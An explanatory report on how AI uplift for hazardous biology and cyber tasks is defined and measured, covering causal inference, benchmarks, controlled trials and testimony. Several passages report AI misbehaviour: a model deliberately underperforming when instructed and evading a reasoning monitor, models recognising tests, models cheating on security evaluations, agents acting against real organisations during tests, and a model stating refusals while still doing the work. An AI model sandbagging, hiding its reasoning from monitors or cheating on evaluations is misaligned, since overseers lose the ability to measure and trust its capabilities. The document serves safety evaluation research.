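# Evidence that AI systems provide uplift for hazardous tasks, and the reliability of testimony

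## What does it mean to say that an AI system provides uplift?

In AI safety, uplift is the difference between how well a person does at a task with an AI system and how well they would do without it. Writers mostly use the word for hazardous tasks, such as producing a pathogen or attacking a computer network. Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, try to judge how much uplift a model would give someone who means harm. Their evidence includes automated tests of the model, controlled trials with volunteers, exercises in which people play attackers, forecasts by specialists, and accounts of real misuse. Each of these has to support a claim about cause and effect, which people tend to state loosely.

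Take the sentence "this chatbot helps an untrained person make a virus". As it stands, nobody could test it.

### What the claim leaves open

"Untrained" does not specify the person, since it could cover someone who has never entered a laboratory or a chemist who has never worked with living cells. Skill with chatbots varies too. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such trials. One expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Working in a group matters too. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into practical capacity.

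The task is just as vague, because making a virus involves several kinds of work: finding information, planning, lab work, and recovering from failures. A chatbot might help a lot with the planning and hardly at all with the lab work.

Uplift also depends on which AI system people use. "AI" in this debate can mean a chatbot or a biological design tool, which is specialised software that predicts, for instance, the structure of a protein. The two help different people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, describes looking up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and struggling to make sense of the results. Safeguards are part of the system too, since a model that refuses dangerous questions gives different help from the same model without refusals. One practitioner interviewed by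 Paskov and colleagues noticed a model starting to refuse far more often after an update. Researchers who missed such a change during a three-month study would unknowingly combine results from different treatments.

Last, a claim of uplift needs a comparison, because uplift is "always relative to something," as another practitioner remarked. The chatbot might be better than no help at all but add nothing to what a web search, a textbook or last year's chatbot provides. Trials of hazardous tasks commonly compare an internet-only arm with an AI arm, whose members may use both the web and the AI system. This distinction is now less clear because search engines include AI-written summaries in their results.

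With these gaps filled, the claim might read: among adults with no laboratory training, eight weeks of access to this version of the chatbot, with its public safeguards on, raises the share who complete a specified task from one percentage to another, compared with the web alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper proposing common standards for such trials, recommends a similar template and says that a claim that doesn't fit it probably overreaches.

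The same paper collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI access, and the UK AI Safety Institute to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant improvement from one model version to the next, which is a different quantity. Developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards, are vague for the same reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material". The effect of AI access can also be negative, despite what the word "uplift" suggests, because a chatbot can waste a person's time or mislead them.

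### Two results, one of them unseen

Statisticians have a notation that makes the definition exact. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out a version that he credited to his colleague Donald Rubin. Give each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result that person would get with access to the system, and Y(0) is the result the same person would get without it. If the task has only success and failure, each is 1 or 0. One person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), and a group's uplift is the average:

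uplift = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

For a person who had access to the AI system, we observe Y(1), their outcome with it. We can never observe their counterfactual, Y(0), which is the outcome the same person would have had without it. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

An average can hide a good deal. Suppose that out of 100 people, 6 would succeed with the system and 2 without it, so that uplift is 4 in 100. At least two quite different groups fit those figures:

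| Kind of person | Y(1) | Y(0) | Uplift | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with the system | 1 | 0 | +1 | 4 | 6 |
| Succeeds only without it | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fails either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 92 |

Suppose an AI system helps four people in group A and hinders none, while in group B it helps six and causes two to fail who would have succeeded alone. Researchers cannot distinguish these groups with a trial that records one result per person, because the net gain is four in both. If the concern is one particular attacker, the average effect may be a poor guide to how the system would affect him, even if it is estimated carefully.

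Still, the average is within reach, because different people can supply its two halves. The difficulty lies in who supplies which. Suppose researchers simply compare people who chose to use the chatbot with people who did not. If the system adds the same amount for everyone, then by Holland's algebra the observed gap between the groups is:

uplift + [average Y(0) among users − average Y(0) among non-users]

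The bracketed term is how much more often users would have succeeded than non-users if neither group had used the chatbot. If 5% of users and 2% of non-users would have succeeded unaided, a useless chatbot would appear to raise the success rate by 3 percentage points.

Self-selection can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, simulates a treatment that lowers patients' outcomes on average, and a "perfect doctor" who gives it only to patients it will not hurt. The treated patients then have better outcomes on average than the untreated ones. People who use a chatbot only where they expect it to help skew their own results in a similar way.

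Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero on average, because prior skill and motivation no longer influence who gets the system. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then have the same average Y(0), so the difference in their success rates estimates uplift. In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, Athey and Imbens (2016) argue that this control over assignment is the special strength of experiments. They also acknowledge that people who consent to join a trial may differ from those who do not, so no design can guarantee that a result carries over to others. This limitation is serious for hazardous tasks because researchers cannot recruit the malicious actors they care about and study students or professionals instead.

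### Ratio and difference

The definition subtracts Y(0) from Y(1), but researchers may also divide. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) allows a difference, a ratio or some other comparison, provided that both outcomes belong to the same set of people. Suppose the success rate is 2% in the internet-only arm and 6% in the AI arm. The risk ratio is the rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the internet-only arm, which gives 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The risk difference is 6% − 2%, or 4 percentage points. ("Risk" is the epidemiologist's word for the probability of an outcome, good or bad.)

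Estimating how many extra successes a system would cause requires the difference between the success rates, not just their ratio. If 1,000 such people attempted the task, the system would raise the number of successes from about 20 to about 60. If the rates were instead 0.02% and 0.06%, the ratio would still be 3, but the system would add only about 0.4 successes per 1,000 attempts. A headline that a chatbot "triples" someone's chances is therefore uninformative without the starting rate. Even a small difference can be worrying, because one extra success could do enormous harm.

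The ratio can help an analyst apply a trial's result to the real world, where the starting rate is usually different. This works only if the system multiplies success by a similar factor in both settings, a large assumption that an analyst cannot check with one trial. Ratios also suit tasks with several stages. A person with a 46% chance of success at each of five stages has about a 2% chance of getting through them all. Raising the chance at each stage to 57% brings the total to about 6%, so help that looks modest at every stage roughly triples the chance of finishing. The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in the internet-only arm succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero.

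The two measures can rank groups in opposite orders. If a well-equipped team's success rate rises from 40% to 50%, its risk ratio is 1.25, compared with 3 for the novices above, but its risk difference is 10 percentage points, compared with their 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same point about states and similarly resourced groups, which may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, although even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more.

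### Four claims that people confuse

To say that an AI system provides uplift is to say that it makes a person more able to do something. People who call a model dangerous may mean this, or they may be making a different claim, such as that the model knows something, that it can do something, or that the world is more dangerous because of it.

A model can answer questions in a field correctly and still provide no uplift, because users may be able to find the same answers with a short search, or may not know what to ask. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks.

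A model "can do" a task if it completes the task when someone sets it to work. How much this capability helps a user depends on the field. A system that could carry out a computer intrusion from start to finish would need little from the user beyond a request that gets past the safeguards. In biology, someone still has to do the lab work. A model that cannot complete any whole task may still help a person who is stuck on one step.

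Whether uplift makes the world more dangerous depends on factors such as how many people would attempt the task, what materials they could get and whether anyone would stop them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a chain from an AI tool to a malicious actor, who designs, produces and releases a biological agent, and then to harm. Help with one step may not increase harm if the actor fails at a later step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin, but its crude release on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, whereas its original plan might have killed hundreds.

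Danger also depends on motive, which uplift does not measure. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and that the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Skill alone evidently does not produce attacks. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about people who have the motive and lack the skill, and the number of peaceful biologists is not evidence about them. The figures do show that a measure of uplift is not enough to determine how much the danger has changed.

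### Tacit knowledge and proxy tasks

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge as well as information. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in text, such as the feel of a piece of equipment or the sense that a culture looks wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) distinguish "real uplift", a gain in what a person can carry out at the bench, from knowledge-based uplift, a gain in what a person can describe. While preparing their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, they watched a version of ChatGPT confidently tell volunteers to press the red button on machines that had no red button. A novice may be stuck at that point, because they lack the tacit knowledge that lets an expert spot the mistake and carry on.

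Researchers cannot responsibly test bench skills by having novices make a pathogen, so trials use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as a hazardous one. The Los Alamos volunteers, for example, tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues want such a task to stay safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and to resemble what the imagined attacker would have to do. It should also be hard enough that few people finish it without AI, because if nearly everyone in the internet-only arm succeeds, the trial cannot show uplift. They expect that finding a task both representative and hard enough would take an immense amount of piloting. A proxy also covers only one route an attacker might take, so a trial that finds no uplift there leaves the other routes untested.

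### Testimony and records

Trials are slow and few, and much of what people believe about uplift comes from testimony. Testimony is what a person or organisation says happened or was possible, when others take it as evidence in place of a measurement or record. A record is a trace from the time of the event, such as a chat log, a lab notebook, a test result, or a forensic image (an exact copy of a computer's storage).

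Philosophers disagree about how much a listener needs before believing a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists think the listener needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists think the listener may trust the speaker unless there is good reason for doubt. In US federal courts, *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, from the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows ordinary witnesses to testify only to matters of which they have personal knowledge. The committee that drafted the rule read this to mean that, for any fact the senses can perceive, the witness must have had the chance to observe it and must have observed it. According to material from Indiana University's law school, the usual test for a child witness is whether the child has enough intelligence to observe,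 recollect and narrate the facts, and a sense of duty to tell the truth.

The reliability of testimony about uplift depends on whether the witness had access to the fact, was competent to judge it, and has no reason to misstate it. A developer reporting on its own model may have excellent access to the logs and staff who understand them, but it may also have a product to sell, which could give it a reason to misstate the results. A specialist giving an opinion usually has not observed the fact firsthand. Rule 602 exempts experts from its requirement of personal knowledge, so their testimony rests mainly on competence.

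Suppose a user who is honest and understands cell culture well says, "Without the chatbot I would never have got the cells to grow." She knows that she used the chatbot, what it told her, and that the cells grew. But her statement is a report of uplift only because it also makes a claim about Y(0), the outcome without the chatbot, which she never observed. She therefore fails the condition of access for that claim. This lack of access is a reason for doubt that defeats even a non-reductionist's presumption of trust, so we do not need to settle the philosophers' dispute here.

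She might reply that she tried without the chatbot the week before and failed. This is better evidence, but it assumes, as Holland spells out, that she would still have failed without the system a week later and that the first attempt did not change her. Similar assumptions are plausible for a light switch, but they are not safe for a person learning a skill, who may have succeeded the second time because she had already failed once. Sometimes there is little doubt that she would have failed without the system, as when the task normally takes years of training and she finished in a week. But that confidence comes from what is known about other people who lacked the system, and her own word adds little to it.

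A complete chat log shows what a person asked and what the system answered far more reliably than memory does, but it does not show what would have happened without the system. Athey and Imbens note that, similarly, no randomised experiment can reveal how one particular firm would have fared had it not merged. Investigators who hold an offender's full chat history face the same limit, so to estimate what the system added, they need evidence about comparable people who worked without it.

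## What can tests of the model alone establish?

Evidence about comparable people takes months to gather, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which a program can run and mark without a user or laboratory. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the biological testing of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

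### How a benchmark works

Early biology benchmarks were easy to dismiss. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* recounts that when some people pointed out that models scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants, others replied that this only measured how well a model could repeat what anyone could look up. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with answers that should be hard to find online. Each of its 322 questions describes a situation in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a photograph, and lists four to ten statements about it. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions. They focused on troubleshooting, which tests tacit knowledge to the extent that it can be put into writing.

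According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. If any combination of statements could be right, random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of success on a question with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance on a question with ten.

SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. The marking explains much of this low score, because the virologists got credit for a question only if they judged every statement in it correctly. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently, will get all six right only about 22% of the time.

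Models now do far better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than any of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model's score as about 54%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's run, the highest SecureBio had seen, and 55.8% in OpenAI's. By the same arithmetic, 57.8% corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly, so the model does outperform the experts, but by less than it appears from the headline scores.

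### Why a low score means more than a high one

Ho and Berg think that a poor result on tests of the model alone is a good sign that the model adds little risk, while a good result is "highly ambiguous". A model that cannot answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through virology, but being able to answer them may not be enough.

A VCT question gives the model a clear description of the situation, written by a virologist, and a list of answers that includes the correct ones. A beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, recognise bad advice, and carry out the remedy by hand with the right equipment, and keep doing this for weeks. Some of the benefit is lost before any laboratory work begins. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices who took the VCT with the help of AI models scored 28%, while the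 latest models alone score 55% to 61%. The novices probably had older models, which would account for part of the gap. A laboratory trial published in February 2026 found no significant uplift for novices.

The table illustrates the asymmetry with invented numbers. It assumes an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the analyst should hold after seeing the score.

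| Kind of test | Chance of a high score if the model could help | Chance of a high score if it could not | Probability it could help, after a low score | Probability it could help, after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, thorough elicitation | 95% | 40% | 8% | 70% |
| Hard test, weak elicitation | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Test that nearly every new model passes | 95% | 90% | 33% | 51% |

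Capability elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. In this example, weak elicitation doesn't change what a high score means, but it makes a low score much less reassuring. An analyst learns little from a test that nearly every model passes. Whether 8% is low enough is a separate question, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm, as SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* stresses.

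Tests of the model alone could rule out uplift for hazardous tasks while models were weak. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most biology benchmarks, and Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, did not meet even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training, though it had not shown that the model would.

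OpenAI is in the same position with Astra, which passes the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. As a precaution, the company therefore treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

OpenAI still uses low scores to rule out the more serious risk that Astra could help an expert create a novel threat or complete the whole process without people. It runs four harder tests built on proxy tasks. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene delivery will assemble. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600, and it missed the other three thresholds too. Ruling out the risk this way depends on the judgements behind the thresholds, which OpenAI set through internal discussion and expert advice. It calls most of them "difficult"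 to set.

### When the system does the whole task

Testing a model alone comes much closer to measuring uplift when the model can carry out a whole computer intrusion. Someone who cannot hack has almost no chance of breaking into a company network unaided, so Y(0) is near zero. If they can start the system and get past its safeguards, their chance of success with it is roughly the same as the system's chance of success on its own.

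To test this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

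AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7% to 65%, so chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

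Newer models have gone further on other tests. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. In July, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

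Still, the simulations are easier than real targets. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders or defensive software, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

The evidence on harder targets is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a widely used browser in a lab setting. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Both findings could be right, because the targets and set-ups differed and OpenAI let Astra run up to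 64 sub-agents with web access. Outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's claim, because it has withheld the browser's name while the makers fix the flaws. Neither exercise shows how an attack would fare against people trying to stop it. That question became more pressing in 2026, when AISI disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations.

Biology has not reached this point. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that models beat human experts on laboratory tasks that consist mainly of writing code. But when SecureBio moved one such task to a real laboratory robot in 2025, a human assistant had to tell the model where the reagents were and send it photographs of the equipment.

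### How tests understate ability

A low score may reflect a weak test. A model does better with good instructions, tools such as web search, and extra training on the subject. The computing budget also matters a great deal. AISI capped its network attack tests at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A determined attacker might spend more. Readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test unless they know how the test was run, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers report which version they tested, which safeguards were on, how they elicited the model's performance, and what result would rule a capability in or out.

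Refusals cause a similar problem, because an ordinary marking scheme counts them as wrong answers. OpenAI also publishes scores in which every refusal counts as a success. This gives an upper limit, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. Its results for Astra on the four tests of laboratory knowledge were:

| Test | Questions | Threshold based on experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
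|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra passes or fails depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. Other testers leave out refused questions, but this can leave few questions to score. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of one SecureBio test, so its high score there reflects less than a tenth of the questions, perhaps the less hazardous ones. On a benchmark from the company LatchBio, described in *We can detect new pathogens in days*, the top model changes from Claude Opus 5 to Grok 4.6 if refusals are counted as failures instead of left out.

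A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The difference can be large. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a task that involved getting past the checks on synthetic DNA orders. The version with safeguards refused, while the helpful-only version set a record. Ruling out a capability requires the helpful-only result, because safeguards can fail.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model then read Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the second model caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably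 could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

This shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, and is no evidence that it does so unprompted. But models often recognise tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This gives testers less reason to assume that a model will behave the same way outside a test, though a model can recognise a test without sandbagging.

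Scores can also be too high. In one security test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspects that recalling published flaws inflated Astra's perfect score. Cheating can inflate scores too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules of AISI's security tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Inflated scores weaken a claim that a model can do something, but they don't undermine a conclusion that it can't, because a model that scores low despite a leak or a shortcut is, if anything, weaker than it looks.

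### What models say about themselves

Asking a model what it can do would cost much less than testing it, but the answer would not be very good testimony. If nobody has tested whether the model can guide a beginner through an experiment, its claim that it can is not based on a test result. Training also shapes the model's answers, so "I can't help with that" might mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that its developer trained it to decline.

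A model that states a refusal may not have actually declined the task. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a series of protein-design tasks, the model sometimes stated a refusal and then did part or all of the work. On one task it stated a refusal in every run, but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Counting its stated refusals would have underestimated how helpful it was.

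Models' statements can also be exaggerated. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's evaluators found that its models were overconfident about implausible ideas and often elaborated on an expert's unworkable proposal instead of advising against it. A model's claims about itself can suggest what to test, but they can't replace testing, and well-designed tests don't rely on them. In one security benchmark that OpenAI uses, an attack counts only if the model retrieves a freshly generated code from the target machine and a separate check confirms that it used the intended flaw.

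### Do these tests measure weapons risk?

Ho and Berg doubt that biology tests measure the danger they are supposed to. They rate the VCT well above the other common benchmarks, some of which resemble science quizzes. In its original form, ProtocolQA asks the model to find errors planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Multiple-choice tests don't measure manual skill or show whether someone could get access to a well-equipped laboratory. Many of the AI companies' other tests are private and described in so little detail that readers have to trust the results, even though the companies have a reason to play down the risk.

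Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4. The tests covered a fair part of the work needed to make a weapon, and could no longer rule out the danger. Ho and Berg also had doubts about the sceptics' case, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

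*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) takes a stricter position, urging policymakers not to rely on or require assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, and to develop assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

SecureBio, which makes the VCT and so has an interest in defending it, has answered this kind of criticism. It concedes that the link between scores and harm is "poorly understood" and that trials in real laboratories would be stronger evidence, but it defends benchmarks mainly on cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again. A large enough laboratory trial costs millions and might happen once a year, far less often than developers release models.

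This is a good argument for using benchmarks to decide which models need closer study. It does not make a high score evidence of uplift, and SecureBio doesn't claim that it does. SecureBio proposes connecting benchmarks to trials by recording where a model gave trial participants inadequate help and checking whether benchmark questions on the same methods reveal the same weakness. A few trials could then help interpret the scores of many later models, as long as the help those models give falls short in similar ways.

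## How is uplift measured in a controlled trial?

In a controlled trial, researchers give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others like them, and compare how many in each group succeed. This comparison, which benchmarks lack, allows a trial to estimate uplift directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, 77 with access to AI models and 76 without. The team describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. It is the main example below because the team published its design in unusual detail.

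Many trials are much harder to learn from. For the RAND working paper *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who discussed 16 studies with between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants and a median of 110. The practitioners did not expect three of these studies ever to be published. Only one practitioner worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about trials that companies run themselves. RAND does not require formal peer review for papers in this series.

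### Participants and tasks

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they decide which of a potential attacker's traits matter and look for volunteers who share them. Hong and colleagues wanted people without laboratory skills, so they admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. The results therefore apply better to students who know some theory than to people who know no biology.

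A team that recruits whoever is convenient may measure uplift for the wrong people. McCaslin and colleagues warn of this in preliminary advice on uplift trials, which appears in an appendix to STREAM, their reporting standard. The standard's first version sets rules only for benchmarks. Employees of an AI company may use the models more skilfully than most attackers would, and people with security clearance may already know the field. Participants who know each other may also collaborate, which would spoil a test of what one person can do.

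Active Site's five proxy tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they require many of the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Written instructions would have removed much of the work that a chatbot might help with.

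The team provided a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial cannot show whether AI helps anyone set one up or obtain materials. Participants also did the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to use the product of each stage in the next. These limits kept the trial safe and short enough to finish in eight weeks. Planning a project on paper would take fewer resources to test, but many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted found such tasks highly dubious as proxies.

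Researchers can run a pilot, a small rehearsal of the trial, to learn whether a task is too easy or too hard. Active Site ran pilots but still misjudged the difficulty, which greatly weakened the trial's statistical analysis.

### The two arms

The arms should differ only in access to the AI system. In Active Site's trial, participants in the internet-only arm could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Participants in the AI arm had the same access, plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If the AI arm had lacked web access, the trial would have compared AI with the web instead of measuring what AI adds to it. The team also blocked email and messaging in both arms, because a participant could otherwise have succeeded with help from a friend in a biology department.

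Training can also bias the comparison. Every participant took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which arm they were in. If only the AI arm had taken it, any biology in the course examples would have given that arm an extra advantage. *Principles and Guidelines*, the workshop paper mentioned earlier, recommends in one of its 33 guidelines for trials that both arms use the same interface, with the AI features turned off for the control group, so that nobody mistakes the effect of better software for the effect of AI. This is easy when the AI is a feature of one program, but much harder when the control group is browsing the open web.

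Researchers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. A trial with safeguards off estimates what people could do if the safeguards failed, while a trial with them on estimates the uplift from the product as sold, at least for users who do not try to get round them. Researchers need to report their choice because readers may otherwise mistake refusals for inability, as with benchmarks. Turning off the classifiers may not remove every refusal, because developers also train models to refuse. A team could test both conditions by adding a third arm, but it would have to recruit about 50% more people.

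### Random assignment and blind assessment

Random assignment prevents the self-selection described earlier. It also stops staff from giving the AI system to the most motivated students, which could make the system appear to help even if it had no effect.

Active Site had an independent statistician assign people to groups, using a program that drew on random numbers published by a US government agency. The team had registered in advance the exact times from which it would take the numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody ran the program repeatedly until the groups looked favourable. The statistician assigned people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions to keep the laboratory from overfilling. For a trial of this size, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends also balancing the groups on AI skill and knowledge of the field. Chance alone can leave small groups unequal, though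 in this trial the groups were similar on everything the team had measured.

In a drug trial, patients in the control group can take a dummy pill. Participants in an AI trial would notice a dummy chatbot, so their expectations can affect the result. Someone who believes in AI may work harder with it, or trust bad advice for longer. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers may want to keep or remove this effect, depending on their question. A real attacker would have expectations too, so the effect belongs in an estimate of real-world uplift, but it makes it harder to compare one model with another.

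A trial can at least keep its assessors from knowing who had the AI system. Active Site's participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers who had no other role in the assessment collected the samples, and the team mixed those from both arms before testing them. Without such precautions, an assessor who expects AI to help may pass a borderline sample because it came from the AI arm. The risk of this bias is greatest when people grade written plans, and smaller when a machine counts living cells, as it did here.

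### Success criteria, pay and registration

A vague criterion lets researchers decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Active Site set a numerical standard for each task. For cell culture, for example, participants had to transfer their cells to fresh containers three times, with at least 85% of the cells alive at the second and third transfers. The trial's primary outcome, the result on which its main conclusion depends, was completing three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

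Participants also need a reason to keep trying. The attackers people fear are persistent, but a student with a summer job may give up after several contaminated dishes. If many people in both arms give up, the measured uplift will be small however useful the AI system is. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the protocol. McCaslin and colleagues suggest bonuses for reaching milestones as well. Paskov and colleagues note that bonuses also give people in the internet-only arm a reason to cheat.

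Hong and colleagues registered the trial's design on a public website before it began, and a detailed analysis plan before anyone learned who had been in which arm. Registration makes it harder to pick the most striking of several results. Besides the primary outcome, they tested four tasks individually, each at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference and the four results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

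A trial's results can also depend on which participants researchers count. Hong and colleagues' main analysis includes everyone assigned to an arm and counts dropouts as failures. A second analysis includes only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The cell culture result is significant in the second analysis but not in the main one. The team named its main analysis in advance, so readers know which result to give priority.

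Researchers can still change a registered plan, as long as they disclose the change and make it without knowing which group it favours. After the trial, but before learning which participants were in which group, Active Site cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach that figure. These safeguards matter more when a sponsor has an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped to pay for this trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

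### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers choose the power they want, guess the success rates in the two arms, and calculate how many people to recruit.

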